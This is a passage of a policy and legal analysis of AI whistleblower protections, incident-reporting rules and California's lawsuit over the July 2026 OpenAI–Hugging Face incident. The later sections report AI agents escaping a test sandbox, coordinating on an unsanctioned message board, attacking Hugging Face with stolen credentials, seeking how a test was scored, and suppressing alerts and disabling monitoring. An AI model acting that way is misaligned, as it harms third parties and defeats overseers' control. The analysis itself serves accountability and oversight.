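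Cooley notes that New York's original RAISE Act banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act does not. The ban would have let a worker report such a release as a breach of the act. Workers now have to rely on the "substantial and specific danger" clause in section 740. That clause is probably good enough in most cases, but a court would have to decide whether a future danger is specific.

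### Four workers and their options

Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco ran the virus test just described, and the company is about to release the model in full compliance with its framework. The engineer's job is to assess this risk, so they are almost certainly a covered employee. The test results should give the engineer reasonable cause if they suggest the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The engineer can go straight to the attorney general, but would risk losing protection by writing to a state legislator about a danger that involves no violation of law.

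In New York the same engineer could write to a legislator, but would normally have to tell a supervisor first. If the supervisor already knows about the test and has approved the release, the engineer can probably skip this step. Even where SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general, it does not give the attorney general any clear power to stop the release.

A contracted tester who found the same danger would be much worse off. California law would probably not protect the tester if the developer ended the contract. New York would protect an individual freelancer, Illinois would apply its three-part test, and S. 1792 would cover the tester expressly. If the tester works for a specialist testing company, the American state laws help less, because they mainly restrict what an employer does to its own workers. The developer could stop hiring the testing company without dismissing anybody.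 European law suits this case better because it covers contractors' staff and protects companies connected with a whistleblower.

The third worker is a data-centre technician who notices that someone is deleting an AI agent's logs. A technician is probably not a covered employee in California unless their job includes protecting model weights. They therefore need reasonable cause to believe that the deletion breaks a law, and no state frontier law requires system logs. The deletion might still be illegal if the developer's framework promises to keep the logs, if the developer is concealing a reportable incident, or if a court has ordered it to preserve the records. A technician is unlikely to know whether any of these conditions applies, and routine deletion can look the same to them as a cover-up.

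New York's law suits the technician better, because a worker who reasonably fears that the company would destroy evidence doesn't have to tell a supervisor first. But the technician must reasonably believe that the deletion is illegal or dangerous. If they work for a separate company that only houses the computers, section 740 may not apply, because it covers the activities of the worker's own employer. In Europe, once the AI Act's logging rules apply, deleting a high-risk system's logs within six months would normally be a breach that the technician could report.

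The fourth, a former employee who tells a journalist about an ignored danger, has almost no protection under the American laws described here. New York's law and S. 1792 cover former employees, and Illinois forbids employers from interfering with a former employee's new job, but none of these laws lists journalists among the people a worker may tell. SB 53 does not mention former employees and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. In New York, the former employee could safely tell a public body, but that would not protect a later interview. A confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement could add to the risk.

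The EU directive protects some disclosures to the press. Workers may speak publicly if they first reported to an authority and it failed to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They may also go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authority is colluding with the company. A former employee who went straight to a newspaper only because it seemed more effective would not be protected.

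### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, restricted the new protections to covered employees, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

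The reasons are not public. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part. The legislature released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but it released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The narrowing disappointed some early supporters. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, argued that employees would need a "crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Wiener had said he knew of no earlier law protecting reports of unsafe but lawful practices, but the Public Press found such protection, for both employees and contractors, in federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways. New York and Illinois also had it in their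 general laws.

The investigation also overstates its case. Its comparison table lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, but section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition may not have caused harm yet. The Public Press seems to have read the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, as a list of what staff may report. For whistleblowers, that list mainly determines which employees are covered. Rosenberg's objection is also too strong, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof.

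The Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will still discourage people from speaking, since nobody can predict with much confidence how many people a new kind of accident would kill. Read literally, SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported a danger to 49 people that broke no law. Another amendment excluded risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee who feared that a lawful military use of a model could go badly wrong might have no protection either.

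### The case for protecting only safety staff

Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrower rule. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He also said Encode took seriously developers' concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". The Institute for Law & AI adds that safety staff are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists could waste a lot of time on false alarms.

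The trade-secret argument is fairly weak, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not to rivals or the press. An official could still leak a secret, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not guarantee confidentiality for reports to the state. But that is a reason to add a guarantee, which would help both whistleblowers and companies.

The concern about poor reports is more serious. The "reasonable cause" test partly addresses it, since a worker who reports a rumour gets no protection. Limiting the law to safety staff excludes people who may be the only witnesses, such as the technician who sees the logs disappear or the contractor who ran the test. A company can also influence who counts as a covered employee by how it divides up responsibilities.

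California could keep the anonymous channel for safety staff, whose expertise makes their reports more useful, and extend protection from retaliation to everyone who works on a frontier model. New York's general law already applies a rule at least that broad to AI companies with staff in the state.

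## Whether whistleblower protections work in practice

No court appears to have decided a retaliation claim under SB 53, which has been in force for eleven months. Most of what outsiders know about AI workers who speak up comes from a few disputes, mainly at OpenAI, in which the parties disagree about the facts. Researchers have better data on workers in other industries who report fraud or unsafe workplaces.

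### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wanted to be free to warn the public about AI, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in the documents.

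Retaliation law did not fit this case well, because Kokotajlo had resigned and the pressure came from a contract that OpenAI put to everyone who left. An SEC regulation, Rule 21F-17, fitted better. It forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The SEC would have had to prove that the agreement impeded such reports, but not that any employee had kept quiet because of it. In 2023 the SEC fined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly for requiring departing staff to declare, before they could collect deferred pay, that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

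In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, then asked Altman about OpenAI's protections to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary". The SEC does not appear to have publicly penalized OpenAI since.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. A promise not to criticise the company in public could still be lawful if it allowed reports to officials. Kokotajlo wanted to speak to the public, so he might face much the same choice today.

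### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which several of them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because most of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law.

The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints in full, calls for four commitments from companies. They would stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress warnings about risk, and would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also tolerate open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets, and would not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. OpenAI replied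 that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

American whistleblower laws would have done little to protect the signatories, because they had written to the public. The current employees among them might have relied on the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that lets workers act together to improve their working conditions. They would have had to prove that the letter concerned those conditions and that the company punished them for it. The Act probably covers a complaint about confidentiality agreements but not a warning about human extinction.

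### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination.

SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not have covered her, since the harm she described was not catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law might have, because it protects complaints to a manager. She would have had to show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online, and that her complaint contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even without the complaint.

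Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing. That may be right, but the timing alone is consistent with both sides' accounts. An employee who has complained may also have broken a workplace rule, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a rule to cite. A court could order both sides to produce emails and witnesses, but the public has only their statements.

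In a similar dispute, a former xAI engineer who now heads a think tank on AI safety sued over his dismissal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it.

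OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

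The researchers have given their own accounts on social media and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation |
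| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Board members and senior executives knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

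OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety group that had worked with METR on the investigation (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information or being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor.

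The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. A leaker would want to use them, but so would anyone careful about security, and the sender cannot use messages that have been deleted to show innocence.

The law would probably not have protected conversations with METR or Redwood, whatever the three said. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted properly.

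A stronger claim would rest on what the researchers said inside OpenAI. If Balesni told a manager that a less monitorable model posed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect that report. He would have to show that he was a covered employee, that he had reasonable cause for his belief, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce the specifics it has kept private and prove that it would have dismissed him for mishandling information even if he had not made the report. Without such a report, he would probably have no claim under either whistleblower law, because a California employer can generally dismiss someone for a poor reason as long as the reason is legal.

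Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as proof that voluntary oversight fails, because OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch works to help AI whistleblowers and, like everyone outside the company, does not know exactly what the three dismissed employees shared. But companies increasingly invite evaluators in, and the case shows that an employee whose job is to talk to them has no clear protection if the company later objects to something the employee said.

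Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI punished those two employees, so stronger protection against retaliation would not have helped. SB 53's anonymous channel might have, because the company must show its directors the reports made through it, while a warning given to a manager need not go further.

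### Evidence from other industries

Employees uncover a substantial share of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how often employees knew of a fraud and said nothing.

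Of the employees whom the researchers could identify by name, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for blowing the whistle.

The legal remedy has often failed whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, lets employees of public companies file retaliation complaints with the US Department of Labor. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. These figures make the law look weaker than it was, because employers tend to settle the strongest claims, settlements do not count as wins, and some of the failed claims surely lacked merit.

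Moberly's explanation is still a warning for AI law. Officials interpreted the act's boundaries strictly, and many employees lost because officials decided the law did not cover them, before anyone had considered why the company dismissed them. SB 53 also limits who is a covered employee, what counts as a catastrophic risk and who may receive a report, and an employer's lawyers will probably argue those points first.

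Workers do seem to report more when retaliation would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied increases in American states' unemployment benefits, which reduce how much a worker loses if fired for complaining. When a state raised its benefits, workers there filed more workplace-safety complaints with the federal regulator. Because states raised benefits at different times, the effect is easier to separate from national trends, although states that raise benefits may differ from others in other ways.

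### Paying for information

Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The largest award was about $279 million.

These totals show that people will come forward for money, but not how many would have done so without it. Dyck and colleagues offer a rough comparison between healthcare and other industries. Because the government is a major healthcare customer, employees there can often sue on its behalf over fraud and keep a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, against 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud may also have been easier for them to spot or prove, so rewards might not explain the whole difference. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had led to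 many frivolous lawsuits.

Rewards create more work for the agency that reads the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

### How far this applies to AI workers

The finding on unemployment benefits probably applies in principle, but the sums are very different. California has long capped its benefit at $450 a week. At that rate, replacing the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk would take about 85 years. The state's maximum penalty for retaliation, $10,000, is 0.5% of that equity. Back pay helps more, but it would fall far short for a worker whose wealth is mostly in shares unless it also covered equity that the dismissal stopped from vesting.

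Equity also creates a conflict of interest that factory workers rarely face. A report that delayed a major release could lower the value of the reporter's shares and those of every colleague. Courts would find this loss hard to remedy because the employer has not taken anything from the reporter.

A dismissed AI researcher often has good prospects because safety groups, universities and rival companies compete for the same skills. Savings from a high salary can also pay for a lawyer. But the field is small, so a reputation for leaking could hurt a researcher's chances at every company that trains frontier models. A foreign employee who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

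The biggest difference is in what people report. An accounting fraud has usually happened already, breaks a well-known law and leaves records. The danger from an AI model may be a probability on which competent colleagues disagree. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AI workers would identify a real danger, although it supports the view that insiders see things that auditors and regulators miss.

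An SEC-style reward would also need a different design. SB 53's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so one breach would not pass the SEC's threshold, and a 30% share would be at most $300,000. If a danger breaks no law, there is no fine to share with the person who reports it. The state could pay fixed awards out of a public fund, but an official would have to decide which warnings about accidents that never happened deserved an award.

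### What companies have published

In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. That October, OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy", which describes an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to regulators.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published part of its approach in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised to provide an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but it does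 not require them to publish the rules for using it.

A written policy is also weak evidence that people trust it. Companies do not appear to publish how many reports they receive, how many they uphold, or how many of the people who reported still work there a year later. Publishing those numbers would disclose little confidential information and would be far more informative than a promise not to retaliate.

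OpenAI's policy did not prevent the confusion of October 2026 either. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct "considered normal last month" can now lead to dismissal, staff have to guess what is allowed. They ask the company to state how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would also protect the company, because it could point to the rule an employee had broken.

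There appears to be no representative survey of how willing AI workers are to report a danger. The nearest evidence is a petition from July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced models. It shows that many are worried and willing to attach their names to a general demand. But signing with a thousand others is much safer than accusing one's own manager, so the petition may be weak evidence of who would do that.

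### Secrets, mistakes and agencies that cannot act

Companies have good reasons to fear leaks. The design of a frontier model is very valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and the results of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Leaks can even damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues say the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

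American law treats confidential reports to officials differently from leaks to the press. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity does not clearly extend to reports of dangers that break no law, which leaves safety staff exposed to liability in the cases that SB 53 was meant to cover.

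Mistaken reports are harder to avoid. An engineer may see an alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem, and an investigation would waste time and perhaps harm innocent colleagues. A company can reduce these reports by telling its staff what it did about earlier ones. An agency can reduce the damage by having someone with technical knowledge read each report before the agency contacts the company.

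California's agencies may struggle to act on whistleblowers' reports. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer could therefore report a risk exactly as the law provides and keep their job, but see no action taken. If that becomes the usual result, later whistleblowers will have good reason to go to a journalist instead.

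### A recipient who understands the report

The Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to be able to raise concerns with an independent body with relevant expertise. That body would need secure systems for dangerous technical material, specialists who could tell a serious finding from a misunderstanding, and a fast route to an official with the power to act. The law would also have to add it to the list of protected recipients so that staff could report to it safely.

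Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which has expertise in aircraft but does not license or punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental rule-breaking if the person reported it promptly. The system has received more than two million reports. It depends on a profession large enough that reports without names are hard to trace, whereas few people run any one test of a frontier model. It also mainly protects people from the regulator, but AI workers mostly fear their employer.

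The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Koch's organisation, lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. This could help an engineer who is unsure whether a result is worrying enough to report. It would not help if the answer depended on confidential details, and a private service cannot protect anyone's job.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services obtain specialist expertise and work closely together, which they could start doing without a new law. In June 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding protections nearly identical to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the annual defence bill. The amendment would not by itself give any agency the staff to assess workers' reports.

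## Incident reports, penalties and the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

Workers can warn the state about a danger before anything goes wrong, but the frontier AI laws also require developers to report to the state any event that counts as a *critical safety incident*. The reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face.

### What a developer has to report

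The Institute for Law & AI quotes SB 53's definition, under which a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authority, which leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

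Deception is the only item on the list that counts even if no one was harmed, but it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois follow California's wording closely.

In the EU's AI Act, the term *serious incident* covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can qualify even if it harms only one person. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

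| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | From 1 January 2027 | In use, but voluntary |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |

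In California, a developer has only 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also require developers to report incidents to its emergency agency. The AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, whose developers must normally report to national authorities within 15 days.

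A Californian report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The European code calls for much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause, and updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor and other government bodies. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. Companies may still announce incidents they have reported, but outsiders will usually be unable to tell whether a company that announces nothing has filed a report.

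No federal law fills this gap. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when certain personal data leak. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has lost data or money.

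### Who enforces the laws and how much they can fine

State attorneys general enforce their states' frontier AI laws in court, and the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of two companies, one that only just counts as a large frontier developer and one that is much bigger.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
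|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Slightly over 3% | 3% |

California caps the penalty at $1 million, and the actual amount depends on how serious the violation was. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

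A state could increase the total fine by proving many violations. If a developer failed to report 80 critical safety incidents, California's maximum fine would be $80 million. That is still only 0.4% of $20 billion, and the state would have to show that each incident met the legal definition.

The financial penalty may matter less to a developer than the lawsuit, which can force it to hand over internal documents and can damage its reputation with customers and staff. But the state has to find out about the violation before it can sue, and a developer that hides an incident also hides the evidence that it had a duty to report it.

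### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. In July 2026 some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

California later told the court that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state said they carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, or almost five a minute.

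The damage was modest for an attack of that size. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, which is compatible with Hugging Face's finding if OpenAI meant its own customers.

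OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had also ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

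### The records behind METR's account

METR investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

To reach these conclusions, METR needed the agents' messages and written reasoning, which almost certainly came from OpenAI, the company that ran the experiment. Hugging Face's records alone would not have been enough, because a victim's logs can show which files an intruder opened and when, but not what 1,200 agents wrote to one another on a computer elsewhere or what each was trying to achieve.

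The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, whereas METR thought they were more concerned with how the test was marked. METR had better evidence on this point, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acted.

OpenAI's records were therefore good enough to reconstruct much of the attack, but nobody used them in time to stop it. They also had a weakness common to any log a company keeps about itself, since METR could study only what OpenAI had recorded and agreed to hand over. Hugging Face's logs provided a partial check because OpenAI did not control them.

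### What OpenAI disclosed and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which alerts OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed report |
| September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation |
| 25 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
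| 30 September | Bonta serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring |
| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI's announcement was prompt compared with the legal deadlines for reporting. OpenAI must have discovered the attack by 21 July, so if the event was reportable, California's 15-day deadline was 5 August at the latest. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have passed by 24 July, and the European code's five-day deadline by 26 July.

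The public heard about other incidents more slowly. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, which would leave at least 53 undisclosed. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach, but outsiders cannot judge that without a description of each one.

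A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, while the California complaint says the agents were in a research environment. The difference matters legally because a developer must provide a transparency report only when it releases a model.

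### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

The escape of hundreds of AI agents may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, although most people would call it one. The first question is whether the Act applied at all. As of January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI considered OpenAI the only publicly known large frontier developer. The company has not published how much computing power it used to train its experimental models, but they probably exceeded the Act's threshold.

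There is no public evidence that the agents stole a foundation model's weights. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or was injured. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but it also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of those thresholds.

The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The exception for evaluations designed to make them do so probably does not apply, because this evaluation tested their hacking skills. But escaping through a flaw in a computer network is not necessarily deception. The state would need evidence that the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, for example by disguising their activity or misleading its monitoring software.

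Bonta alleges something close to this when he says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents in the July attack did so, the remaining question is whether they showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a good argument that they did, because 700 agents working together against a real company, unnoticed by their developer, could have attacked a hospital or a power company instead. OpenAI could answer that agents trying to learn how a test was scored had no reason to attack a hospital or a power company.

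The behaviour OpenAI reported in October fits the definition better. The agents involved were doing ordinary internal work and interfered directly with the systems for monitoring them. The state would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported either event to the Office of Emergency Services, whose records are confidential.

Europe's code covers the July attack more clearly, because it calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life. But OpenAI could dispute whether the AI Act applied to an experimental model it had not put on the market. The Commission also could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August, after the attack.

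### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, in San Francisco Superior Court. He mainly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Vinyas (2026) sets out the legal claims in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong.

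The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that it was unfair to develop such capable models without matching safeguards, and fraudulent to mislead the public about their safety. He also counts the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials as deception by the company. According to the law firm O'Melveny, another Californian law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI would therefore struggle to use the defence that the agents acted autonomously.

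The second claim is *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that interferes with a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California courts have extended it well beyond such cases. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device. OpenAI can reply that the agents attacked particular companies and that any risk to everyone else is too speculative to be a nuisance.

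Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI has withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Bonta alleges that the company responded to the subpoenas with little beyond public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

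The state wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the practices and fix whatever is causing the nuisance;
- make it repay money, and surrender profits, that it gained through unfair competition;
- fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would pay $400,000 between them. But courts can count violations in other ways, including by the number of misleading messages a company sent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

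OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

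The complaint about being singled out has some support. Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic said some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Four nonprofits have also sued five AI companies together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists two incidents that news reports attribute to Anthropic's models: a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia's vote-count data behind a paywall. But other companies' failures do not refute the allegation that OpenAI broke its promises about monitoring. Pusateri's statement, as Boone reports it, also does not explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

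### Why SB 53 seems to be missing from the suit

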